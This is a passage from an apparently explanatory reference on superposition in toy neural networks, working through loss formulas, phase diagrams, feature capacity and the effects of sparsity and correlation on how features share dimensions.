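If feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I, at most 1, then sharing costs (1 + I)p² and ignoring feature 2 costs Ip. Sharing is better when

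$$p < \frac{I}{1+I}$$

The ignored feature doesn't have to be read as 0, however. A bias of p on its reader makes the output equal to the feature's mean, which lowers the cost of ignoring it to Ip(1 − p). Sharing is then better when

$$p < \frac{I}{1+2I}$$

This second comparison gives only the ignored feature a bias. A small positive bias also helps the shared readers by slightly improving their outputs when both features are active. If the two opposite directions have equal length, and that length and all the biases are optimal, sharing has the lower loss when p is below ½ and p(1 − p) is below I/(1 + 3I). Different lengths can extend this range. For I = 0.1 and p = 0.1, directions of +1 and −0.6 with a bias of 0.06 on feature 2's reader give a loss of 0.0079, compared with 0.0090 for ignoring feature 2. The table shows the highest p at which sharing has the lower loss under each of the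 three rules.

| Importance of feature 2 | Ignored feature read as 0 | Ignored feature read as its mean | Best biases on both sides, directions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.084 |

For an unimportant feature, the three rules nearly agree, and the limit on p is close to I. Storing this feature brings a small benefit but puts the other feature's full importance at risk whenever both are active.

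Sharing is more favorable when feature values are graded than when they are on-off. When both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. If active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the toy model, this gives an average squared error of 1/6 per feature when both are active. Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of p/3 if its output is always 0, or p/3 − p²/4 if its output is always its mean. If the features are equally important and an ignored feature's output is its mean, sharing without biases is better up to p = 0.57, compared with 0.33 for on-off features.

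Opposite directions of length 1 are not always the best way for two features to share a dimension. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for two graded features in one dimension without biases. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are both about 0.71, with the same sign. Each read then returns half the sum of the two values, which is a reasonable guess if both features are usually active.

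We can use the same arithmetic to decide when to keep all three directions at 120°. For on-off features of equal importance, this arrangement has an average loss of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Two alternatives also fit in two dimensions. Dropping one feature and replacing it with its mean gives a loss of p(1 − p), while storing two features in opposite directions and giving the third its own dimension gives a loss of 2p². All three options have a loss of 2/9 at p = ⅓. The 120° arrangement is best below that value, and dropping a feature is best above it.

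A wider layer can always use the two-feature solution. If d features have a dimension each, the layer can store one more feature in the direction opposite any of them without disturbing the rest. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use this construction in *Emergent phases of superposition* to show that, in their model, storing the extra feature always lowers the loss compared with dropping all but d features, provided the features are independent, equally important and sparse enough. It is harder to determine how many more features the layer should store.

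### Adding a feature to a crowded layer

Expanding the loss by number of active features works best when inputs have very few active features. With five features and p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one and 2% have two or more. In the million-feature layer of width 4,096 with 50 active on average, only about one input in 10²⁰ has exactly one active feature. The square-root law for interference is more useful for a layer like this.

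The following estimate is original to this reference and assumes random unit directions, tied readers, independent features and active values of 1. The existing features have average importance Ī, and the new one has importance I and activation probability p′. Whenever the new feature is active, it adds 1/d on average to the squared noise in any read it disturbs.

With unfiltered linear readers, it disturbs all m existing reads. The benefit is p′I and the cost to the other features is p′mĪ/d, so the new feature must satisfy at least

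$$\frac{I}{\bar I} > \frac{m}{d}$$

In the million-feature layer, a new feature would have to be 244 times as important as the average feature to lower the loss. Even that would not be enough for a feature of typical frequency. Its own read contains noise of variance k/d on every input, whether or not the feature is active, which adds Ik/d to the loss. This exceeds the benefit unless the feature's frequency p′ is above k/d, which is 0.012 here, and a typical feature has a frequency of 0.00005.

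Now suppose that ideal filters set every inactive read to exactly zero and leave the active reads alone. The new feature then disturbs only the k reads of the features active with it, at a cost of p′kĪ/d. Its own read is noisy only when it is active, which costs p′Ik/d. The condition for a lower loss becomes

$$I\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right) > \bar I\,\frac{k}{d}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{I}{\bar I} > \frac{k}{d-k}$$

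With k = 50 active features and d = 4,096, the new feature needs about 1.2% of the average importance to lower the loss. This minimum rises to about 5% with 200 active features and 32% with 1,000. At k = d/2 it reaches 100%, so a feature of average importance no longer lowers the loss. The number of stored features m does not appear in the condition because ideal filters remove interference from all inactive reads.

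### The cost of real filters

Guo and colleagues calculate what filtering costs for tied readers with a bias and a ReLU. They assume equally important and equally frequent features, nearly normal interference, and a set of directions that meets the Welch bound. If active values have mean μ and standard deviation s, the calculation has three steps:

1. The noise in a read has variance k(μ² + s²)/d. To keep it out of inactive reads, the bias must be roughly √(2 ln(1/p)) times the noise's standard deviation.
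2. This bias lowers every active read by the same amount. Longer directions can correct the read of an average value, but they leave larger values too high and smaller ones too low. The remaining error is therefore proportional to s².
3. Adding this error up over all stored features gives a total that grows as k²:

$$\text{interference loss} \approx \frac{2 s^2 k^2}{d}\,\ln\frac1p$$

The formula holds when k is much smaller than d and ln(1/p) is large. It leaves out the ordinary noise in active reads, which is the only source of added loss that remains under ideal filtering. A fuller expression in the same paper includes this noise. For the million-feature layer with values spread evenly between 0 and 2, the fuller expression implies that a new feature needs about 6% of the average importance instead of 1.2%.

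An additional feature raises k by p, so the interference loss grows by p · 4s²k ln(1/p)/d. Dropping the feature would cost about p(μ² + s²). Storing it is therefore worthwhile as long as

$$k < \frac{\mu^2+s^2}{4s^2}\cdot\frac{d}{\ln(1/p)}$$

With values spread evenly between 0 and 2, the first factor is 1 and the limit is k < d/ln(1/p).

Storing a new feature adds interference error to its own read and slightly increases the error in every other feature's read. Those increases add up to as much as the error in its own read, so the new feature's total effect is twice the average interference loss per stored feature. At the limit, that average is only half the loss from dropping a feature, so using the average instead of the total effect would put the limit twice as high. The estimate with ideal filters contains the same two equal parts when I = Ī.

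If k counts all the active features in the data, the same condition gives the width at which the layer should store every feature. This width is proportional to k ln(1/p), or k ln(m/k), as is the width that basis pursuit needs. For 10,000 features with 50 active and values between 0 and 2, the formula gives about 265 dimensions. Guo and colleagues trained networks on such data, and all features had substantial directions at widths of 350 and above.

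The formula is less reliable for the spread s of active values. It predicts that a wider spread requires more width, but the trained networks needed less width as the spread grew. The full numerical calculation gets this trend right, but slightly overestimates the loss once all features are stored, because training shapes the interference. At larger widths, the trained directions produced fewer large positive interference values than normal noise with the same variance, so less noise passed the threshold.

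### Where the gains stop

The limit is easier to see when features are on or off and read with a hard threshold, because the only errors are then false positives and misses. The table extends the million-feature example and is also an original calculation. The width stays at 4,096, every feature has p = 0.00005 and the same importance, and each row uses its best threshold. "Loss removed" is the number of active features minus the number of errors, since ignoring the stored vector would cause one error per active feature.

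| Features stored | Active per input | Best threshold | False positives | Misses | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 50 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 50.0 |
| 2.0 million | 100 | 0.74 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 93.0 |
| 2.8 million | 140 | 0.84 | 8.0 | 26.8 | 105.2 |
| 4.0 million | 200 | 0.98 | 17.1 | 94.1 | 88.8 |

The second million features are almost as useful as the first. The next 800,000 add 40 active features per input but lower the loss by only 12. Beyond about 2.8 million features, each additional feature causes more errors than it prevents, although the reader for that feature may still work fairly well.

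Adding features causes errors in two ways. Each new feature adds a reader that can produce false positives, and it also raises k, which increases the noise in every read. The second effect is much larger here. Doubling the number of readers without changing k would raise false positives only from 0.01 to 0.02 at the same threshold. Doubling k as well raises total errors from 0.025 to 7, even with a new threshold.

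The best threshold reaches 1 at about k = d/(2 ln(1/p)), which is 207 in this example. At that point, the readers miss half of the active features. The most useful number of features is below this point. The constant differs from the one for graded values and ReLU readers, but the number of active features a layer can usefully hold still scales with d/ln(1/p).

### What a feature's own rarity changes

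Rare features are not necessarily the best candidates for superposition, because rarity reduces both the interference they cause and the benefit of storing them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that a frequent feature affects more examples, so the same overlap adds more to the loss. But ignoring a rare feature causes an error on fewer inputs, so storing it lowers the loss by less.

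With ideal filtering, the benefit and both increases in loss are proportional to p′, so p′ cancels exactly from the condition on importance. The same is true of the one-active loss. In the toy model from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), each feature's probability multiplies both the error in reading that feature and the interference it causes in others.

The two-feature example shows what matters instead. Suppose feature 1 has importance 1 and probability $p_1$, and feature 2 has importance I and probability $p_2$. Ignoring feature 2 costs $Ip_2$, and sharing costs $(1+I)p_1p_2$. The factor $p_2$ cancels, so sharing is better when

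$$p_1 < \frac{I}{1+I}$$

Of the two features' frequencies, only feature 1's affects whether adding feature 2 to the same direction lowers the loss. If feature 1 is active on 1% of inputs and I is 0.1, sharing lowers the loss whether feature 2 is active on one input in a hundred or one in a million. Sparsity across the whole layer makes superposition worthwhile because it keeps the number of other active features low.

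A feature's own rarity still matters in three ways. First, a rarer feature brings a smaller gain, even when the gain is still positive. A feature active on one input in a million can lower the loss only on that input, so a fixed penalty, such as one on large weights, can outweigh the gain.

Second, if a layer has to drop one of two features, the expected loss from dropping either one is that feature's importance times its probability. In the example, dropping feature 2 gives a lower expected loss than dropping feature 1 only if $Ip_2 < p_1$.

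Third, a rare feature is harder to filter, because its best threshold rises with ln(1/p′). This has little effect when the noise is low. With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the best reader for a feature that is active on one input in a billion misses it only 1.3% of the time. With 140 active features, the miss rate rises to 87%, compared with 8% for a feature with p′ = 0.001.

Rare features are the first to stop being worth storing as a layer fills up. When Guo and colleagues trained toy networks on features of equal importance but unequal frequency, the rarest were the last to receive directions as the width increased. Elhage and colleagues found a similar effect in a network that stored five features as a pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other directions moved closer to it. Once it was rare enough, the network dropped it and stored the remaining four as two opposite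 pairs.

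## Which features get a dimension, a share of one, or nothing

When a layer is too narrow to store every feature well, a feature can get a dimension of its own, a share of one, or no direction. Which of these it gets depends on its importance and sparsity and on those of the other features.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model on 20 features in 5 dimensions. The importance of feature i was $0.7^i$, so the most important feature counted almost 900 times as much as the least important. They trained several networks at different levels of sparsity, and a linear model for comparison. Within each network, all 20 features had the same activation probability.

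Two measurements classify each feature in a trained network. The squared length of its direction is near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if it doesn't. The second measurement projects all other feature directions onto this one and adds up the squares:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The sum is 0 for a feature with its own dimension. When it is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate the feature's readout as strongly as the feature itself can.

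The linear model stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other 15. With a ReLU, the network did the same when every feature was active on every input. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them. The less important features began to overlap first, and the most important ones overlapped only at higher sparsity. The first features to overlap pointed in opposite directions, and other arrangements appeared as the number of stored features grew. Training on 80 features in 20 dimensions, with importance $0.9^i$, produced essentially the same pattern at a larger scale.

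### Phase diagrams for two and three features

Many features change at once in that experiment, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1, and varied the importance I of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10 and the activation probability p of both features from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The result is a phase diagram, a map of which outcome occurs at each combination of I and p, with sharp boundaries between its regions.

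To explain them, the researchers calculated the loss for three candidate arrangements. The formulas below follow from the earlier two-feature example, with active values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Stored features have no bias, and the output for a dropped feature is its mean.

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Store only feature 1 | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Store only feature 2 | p/3 − p²/4 |
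| Store both in opposite directions | (1 + I)p²/6 |

At p = 0.1, storing only feature 1 gives the lowest loss when I is below 0.057, sharing is best from there up to I = 17.5, and storing only feature 2 is best above that. At p = 0.5, sharing is best only between I = 0.67 and I = 1.5. The three regions meet at I = 1 and p = 0.57, and sharing is never best when p is higher than that.

Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly with I, but the arrangement with the lowest loss switches where two of the loss curves cross. At p = 0.1 and I = 0.057, the length of feature 2's direction jumps from 0 to 1. The lowest loss is continuous there, but its slope with respect to I drops from 0.031 to 0.0017. Physicists call a transition with this kind of abrupt change in slope first-order.

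For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the third feature and compared four candidates:

- drop the third feature;
- drop one of the other two;
- pair the third feature with one of the others, in opposite directions;
- pair the other two and give the third its own dimension.

Both the calculated and the trained diagrams again had sharp boundaries. The calculation left out a fifth candidate, the triangle with directions at 120°, and whether that matters depends on the feature values. For three equally important on-off features, the earlier calculation showed that the triangle does better than an opposite pair when p is small. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an opposite pair plus a dedicated dimension has a loss of p²/3. In the triangle, when two features are active, each read is too low by its own value or half the other's, whichever is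 smaller, which gives a slightly higher loss of about 3p²/8. Elhage and colleagues describe the equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equal features, but for the evenly spread values they used, the opposite pair has the lower loss by this calculation.

### McGrath's exact calculation and the limits of training

Comparing a few candidate arrangements can miss others that lie between them. McGrath's exact calculation for two features in one dimension, without biases, covers every pair of weights. McGrath split the inputs by which features are active and, in each case, replaced the ReLU by integrating only where its input is positive.

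The exact loss confirmed most of the phase diagram. But as sparsity changes, the best weights sometimes move smoothly from one arrangement to another instead of jumping. According to McGrath, this explains why the trained diagram is blurred near the point where the three regions meet. McGrath calls the arrangement with two equal weights of the same sign, described earlier, the "confused feature" regime. The change from opposite directions to this regime does appear to be a jump.

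The regime depends on the layer having no biases. For two equally important features, storing their sum gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as storing one feature and outputting the other's mean. In both cases the layer stores one linear combination of the features and loses the variance in the perpendicular direction. Storing the sum needs no bias, so it has an advantage when the layer has none. With biases, the two arrangements tie if the features are equally important; otherwise, storing only the more important one is better.

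Some of McGrath's loss surfaces have two minima. Near a transition, a much smaller range of starting weights can lead to the lower minimum than to the higher one, so a trained network may end up in the worse arrangement. Shi and colleagues therefore stress that phase diagrams from trained networks show the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best ones.

Undertrained networks can also appear to use superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a replication that included networks with 20 equally important features in 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. In the first attempt, about 82% of features were still classified as sharing dimensions at an activation probability of 0.01. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions converge slowly, and the fixed number of training steps was too small.

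### Equal features and fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on 400 equally important and equally sparse features, with 30 dimensions to store them in, to see how features share dimensions when none has an advantage. They divided the 30 dimensions by the sum of the squared lengths of all feature directions, which gives roughly the number of dimensions per stored feature. This ratio fell as the features became sparser, but it stayed near 1 over one range of sparsity and near ½ over another, wide range. At ½, the network stored about 60 features as 30 opposite pairs.

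When the researchers calculated each feature's share of a dimension separately, the values clustered at several fractions, a pattern the average hides. Each fraction matches a geometric shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

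The shapes occupy perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes do not interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and a pair that points in opposite directions, perpendicular to the triangle's plane. The three features in the triangle then have ⅔ of a dimension each and the two in the pair have ½ each, which adds up to 3.

Elhage and colleagues warn that these neat shapes may be partly specific to the toy model. Two of those colleagues, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later found that the shapes are often cleaner when more features compete for the same dimensions and when training lasts longer.

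Guo and colleagues trained much larger toy networks on 10,000 interchangeable features and found gradual changes instead of sudden ones. In narrow layers, some features had directions of similar, substantial length, while the rest had directions of almost zero length. The fraction of features in the first group grew continuously with width until it included all of them. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so a network can drop some features while storing others in superposition.

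The split also affects how the loss depends on the layer's width d. When many features lack a direction, they account for most of the loss, which falls slowly as the layer widens. Once every feature has a direction, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/d. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports a matching result for features of unequal frequency. When a network stores only some of them, its loss follows the total frequency of the features it leaves out.

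### Capacity and why it adds up to at most d

The fractions in the table are values of a quantity that Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality and Scherlis and colleagues call capacity. The capacity of feature i is

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes j = i, so capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others and falls as overlaps grow. Each feature in an opposite pair has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and each of three features at 120° to one another has capacity 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. A feature with no direction has capacity 0.

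For uncorrelated features with equal variance, Scherlis and colleagues show that $C_i$ is also the squared correlation between a feature's value and its tied linear read. A ReLU reader can do much better than this linear read. For example, each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of ½, but a ReLU reads it perfectly unless both features are active.

Capacities cannot add up to more than d. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof using the matrix $F = \sum_j w_j w_j^\top$. In the first case, the directions span all d dimensions, so F has an inverse.

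1. The denominator of $C_i$ equals $w_i^\top F w_i$.
2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to $F^{1/2}w_i$ and $F^{-1/2}w_i$, gives
$$\lVert w_i\rVert^4 \leq (w_i^\top F w_i)(w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i)$$
Dividing by the denominator gives $C_i \leq w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i$.
3. Adding up the right-hand sides over all features gives the trace of $F^{-1}\sum_i w_i w_i^\top = F^{-1}F$. This is the d × d identity matrix, whose trace is d.

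If the directions span fewer than d dimensions, the same argument inside their span gives a smaller limit.

The total capacity reaches d only if the features divide into groups in perpendicular subspaces and each group forms a tight frame. In a tight frame of unit vectors, each feature's capacity is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, which explains the fractions in the table. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and widths from 16 to 512. They found that total capacity was close to the width throughout, though the gap was slightly larger at high sparsity.

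That result is less surprising in the narrow networks. The total capacity of m random unit directions in d dimensions is about md/(m + d). For 1,024 features, that is 98% of the width in 16 dimensions and 67% in 512. A total near the limit in 512 dimensions is therefore evidence that training has organised the directions.

### Where an extra share of a dimension helps most

Since total capacity is limited, Scherlis and colleagues treat storage as dividing a fixed budget among features. If giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, and every division of the budget corresponds to some set of directions, then the best division follows from the marginal value of capacity, which is how much the loss falls when a feature gets slightly more.

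If two features share a dimension and one has a higher marginal value, moving capacity from the other to it lowers the loss. At the optimum, all features with capacities between 0 and 1 must therefore have the same marginal value. A feature with its own dimension can have a higher marginal value because its capacity cannot exceed 1, and a dropped feature can have a lower one because its capacity cannot go below 0.

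Equal marginal values are stable only if returns diminish, meaning that each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the one before. If each increase helps more than the one before, moving capacity from one feature to another keeps lowering the loss until one of them has a full dimension or the other has none. Every feature then gets a full dimension or none, and the layer stores no features in superposition.

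### A model with an exact solution

The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, in which sparser features have a higher kurtosis κ, makes it possible to calculate returns exactly. With unequal importances $v_i$, the target is $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$. If $n_i$ is the squared length of feature i's direction, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \left[(\kappa-1)(n_i - v_i)^2 - 2n_i^2 + \frac{2n_i^2}{C_i}\right]$$

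The last two terms are the interference, because the definition of capacity makes $n_i^2/C_i$ the sum of feature i's squared overlaps, including the one with itself. Once the capacities are known, each feature's contribution depends only on its own capacity and length. For a given capacity, the best squared length is

$$n_i = \frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{\kappa - 3 + 2/C_i}$$

Dropping the feature would result in a loss of $(\kappa-1)v_i^2$. Storing it at this length removes a fraction $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa-3+2/C_i)$ of that loss. The table shows this fraction for three values of κ.

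| Capacity | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the features' kurtosis κ is 100, half a dimension brings a feature nearly the full benefit, so the total benefit is much higher if two features share a dimension than if one takes all of it. At κ = 2, half a dimension brings only a third of the benefit, so it is better to give the whole dimension to one of two equal features. The switch happens at κ = 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, where benefit is proportional to capacity.

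The marginal value of capacity is $2n_i^2/C_i^2$, so at the optimum $n_i/C_i$ has the same value, λ, for all features that share dimensions. Substituting the best length and solving for capacity gives

$$C_i = \frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i/\lambda - 2}{\kappa - 3} \qquad (\kappa > 3)$$

A result below 0 means that the layer drops the feature, and a result above 1 means that the feature has its own dimension. The value of λ has to make all the capacities add up to d. The layer therefore treats features in three ways:

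- **Own dimension:** $v_i \geq \lambda$.
- **Shared dimension:** $2\lambda/(\kappa-1) < v_i < \lambda$.
- **No direction:** $v_i \leq 2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$.

If κ is at most 3, an optimal layer stores the d most important features and drops the rest. When κ is exactly 3, features tied in importance can also share dimensions without changing the loss.

If a feature's only nonzero values are equal and opposite, κ is 1/p, which exceeds the threshold of 3 when p is below ⅓. If its active values are distributed uniformly around zero, κ is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6.

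With p = 0.01 and two equal and opposite values, κ is 100, and features share dimensions over a roughly 50-fold range of importance. If λ is 1, the formula gives these capacities:

| Importance $v_i$ | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0 |

Importance here is a coefficient in the target, whereas in the ReLU toy model it multiplies the squared error. Dropping a feature raises the loss by $(\kappa-1)v_i^2$, so a 50-fold range in $v_i$ produces about a 2,500-fold range in that increase.

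The same solution can be applied to 20 features in 5 dimensions, with $v_i$ falling as $0.7^i$. Solving for λ at four levels of kurtosis gives the following division:

| Kurtosis | Features with their own dimension | Features that share | Features dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 18 | 0 |

At κ = 100, the two most important features leave three dimensions free, and eleven other features share them. Scherlis and colleagues prove that for any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to d, there are directions that give the features those capacities, so a layer can achieve each of these divisions.

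### Which conclusions depend on the model

Both models predict that very important features get their own dimension, that unimportant ones get none, and that sparsity widens the range of importance in between, where features get a share of one. Scherlis and colleagues checked this by training networks on six features in three dimensions, using quadratic, ReLU and GELU activation functions, and varying the importance of one feature. In their own model, with all three functions, that feature's capacity jumped from zero to a full dimension when features were frequent and changed gradually when they were sparse.

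The kurtosis threshold, κ = 3, is specific to the quadratic model. Its derivation assumes features with mean 0 and a loss on a single summed output. In the ReLU toy model, features are never negative and the loss counts each feature's error separately, so κ = 3 has no special significance there.

The two models also differ in how much capacity a shared feature gets. In the quadratic model it rises steadily with importance, while in the ReLU model it stays near ½ over a large region, where features form opposite pairs. Scherlis and colleagues relate this to two ways of using the full capacity. One large tight frame can divide its dimensions among features in any proportions, but each feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. Many small perpendicular groups can each have their own scale, but the capacities in each group must add up to a whole number. The best lengths in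 the quadratic model already meet the large frame's length condition, so one large frame suits it. The ReLU model seems to benefit more from scaling small groups separately.

The models differ most for very important features. With κ = 100 and six features in three dimensions, the quadratic model drops the varied feature if its importance is below 0.033 times that of the others, and gives it a full dimension above 2.4 times. The upper threshold never exceeds 2.5 times, however sparse the features are. In ReLU networks of the same size, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This may be because two features stored in opposite directions disturb each other only when both are active. In the two-feature formulas at p = 0.01, storing them this way remains best until one is nearly 200 times as important as the other. When six features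 had five dimensions, such important features no longer shared a dimension in the ReLU networks. A layer with only one more feature than dimensions can pair two less important features instead.

A network's architecture also affects which features get a dimension. A mixture-of-experts network sends each input to some of several subnetworks, called experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) maps a separate phase diagram for each expert and reports that the experts arrange features differently from an ordinary network. The least favoured feature was also much more likely to keep a direction than in an ordinary network, because the experts together have more capacity.

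### Features that differ in sparsity

Real features are unlikely to be equally frequent. When Guo and colleagues gave 10,000 equally important features unequal frequencies, the more frequent ones received directions first and got a larger share of the dimensions. Their reads therefore contained less interference and needed less filtering, so their directions were shorter and their biases less negative. With uneven frequencies, the layer had to be wider before every feature had a direction, but the loss was lower for a given average number of active features.

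Jain (2024) found an apparently opposite result in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*. Jain trained the ReLU model on five features in two dimensions, with eight random starts for each of four cases. No network stored all five features, and many stored only about three.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| More important features are more frequent | Fewest features stored; the most important get their own dimensions |
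| More important features are rarer | Every stored feature shares |
| Frequencies are random | Some features share and others have their own dimension |
| Importance is equal, frequencies differ | The most frequent features get no direction |

The first two results fit the earlier rule that a second feature can share a dimension with little interference only if the feature already there is rarely active. Sharing a dimension with an important feature therefore causes more interference when that feature is frequently active than when it is rare.

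Jain also compared the four cases to one with uniform sparsity, using 80 features in 20 dimensions. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the feature vectors' squared lengths, was 7.55 with uniform sparsity and between 4.98 and 6.6 in the other cases. Squaring these values gives a rough count of stored features, which is 57 with uniform sparsity and 25 to 44 in the other cases. Uneven sparsity explains this difference only if the average number of active features was similar in all cases.

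The claim that five features never all fit is also uncertain, because some of Jain's networks may have stopped at a worse arrangement than the best one. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two dimensions unusually hard to train, and had to fit each one several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss.

The last case surprised Jain, who had no clear explanation. One commenter suggested that frequent features are dropped because they take up the most room, and another that the bias can supply the value of a feature that is almost always active. The loss formulas support both ideas. Replacing a feature by its mean adds 1/12 to the loss whether the feature is always active or active a third of the time, but the always-active feature causes interference on every input.

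Suppose five equally important features have activation probabilities of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Among arrangements that use only dedicated dimensions and opposite pairs, without biases on stored features, the best one drops the always-active feature and stores the other four as two pairs. Its loss is 0.150, compared with 0.182 for the best arrangement that keeps the always-active feature. If every probability is 100 times smaller, the best arrangement of this kind drops the rarest feature instead. Most features in Guo and colleagues' experiments were that rare, so their results are compatible with Jain's if Jain's most frequent features were active on most inputs.

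## When features occur together

The √(k/d) rule assumes that whether two features' directions overlap is unrelated to whether the features occur together. Random directions satisfy this assumption, so the rule holds for them even when features are correlated. Trained directions may not, because gradient descent adjusts them on inputs in which certain features often occur together.

### How a small shared overlap adds up

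Suppose a reader's overlaps with the k active features average c instead of zero, and every active feature has the value 1. The interference is then

$$k c \;\pm\; \sqrt{k/d}$$

The random part still mostly cancels, but the shared part has the same sign for every feature, so it grows in proportion to k. It exceeds the random part when c is above $1/\sqrt{kd}$. With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, this threshold is 0.0022, about a seventh of the typical overlap between two random directions.

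| Average overlap c | Shared part, 50 active | Shared part, 200 active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Random part, for comparison | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The shared part of the interference usually depends on the topic, so a fixed bias cannot subtract it. For example, a reader that overlaps positively with fifty sports features gets a large false signal from every sports report but none from a recipe.

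For active features, the shared part can help or harm. Their average read is still the squared length of the stored vector divided by k:

$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{k} = 1 + (k-1)\,\bar c$$

where $\bar c$ is the average overlap between two active features. A squared length can't be negative, so interference can at worst cancel the whole signal on average, as it does when all three directions at 120° are active. Positive overlaps can raise the average read far above 1.

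### Opposite directions or similar ones

Two on-off features in one dimension show how correlation changes the best arrangement. The features are equally important, and each is active with probability p. When one is active, the other is active with probability r, which equals p if the features are independent.

With opposite directions, the earlier loss of 2p² becomes 2pr. In the same-direction arrangement that McGrath described, each read is half the sum of the two values. These reads are exact when both features or neither are active, and each is off by ½ when only one feature is active, so the average loss is p(1 − r).

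| Chance r of the other being active | Loss, opposite directions | Loss, same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | p |
| 0.1 | 0.2p | 0.9p |
| ⅓ | 0.67p | 0.67p |
| 0.8 | 1.6p | 0.2p |
| 1 | 2p | 0 |

Storing only one feature and outputting the other's mean gives a loss of p(1 − p), which is never the lowest loss of the three options when p is below ⅓. Features that never occur together can share a dimension without any loss, however frequent each is. Features that nearly always occur together can also share a dimension, but only if they point in the same direction.

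Ivanov and colleagues call the first kind of sharing incidental and give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, two topics that rarely appear in the same text. They contrast this with structural interference, where features such as the days of the week share a subspace because of how they are related.

### Correlated features in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested both kinds of correlation in their ReLU toy model. In a correlated set, either all features were active or none were, though their values varied independently. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature was active at a time.

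Anti-correlated features tended to interfere with one another, mostly negatively. Correlated features were orthogonal if the layer had enough dimensions. In a larger network with two correlated sets, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. Two sets of three features in three dimensions often formed an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set.

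With less room, correlated features moved close together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. The reason is visible in the reads when the directions have unit length and both members of one pair have the value 1.

| Angle between the two active features | Their reads | Highest read of an inactive feature |
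|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| 180° | 0 and 0 | 0 |

When two features with adjacent directions occur together, each increases the other's read, and they cause no false positives. Making the directions slightly shorter brings both reads back to 1. If the two directions are 120° apart, the feature whose direction lies between them gets a higher read than either, and if they are 180° apart, the two features cancel.

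As Elhage and colleagues made the features less sparse, the two directions in each pair merged. The layer then stored only the pair's principal component, proportional to the sum of the two values, and lost the difference between them. When features were frequent, the whole solution became equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Shi and colleagues caution that the arrangement depends on the distribution of feature values and the training objective as well as on correlation.

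### Real word correlations

These sets have very simple correlations. To get the correlations of real text while still knowing the true features, Prieto and colleagues used a bag of words, which lists the words that occur in a passage but ignores their order. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each word was one feature, with the value 1 if it occurred in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. They trained the tied ReLU model on about 1.6 million such blocks and used another 180,000 for validation.

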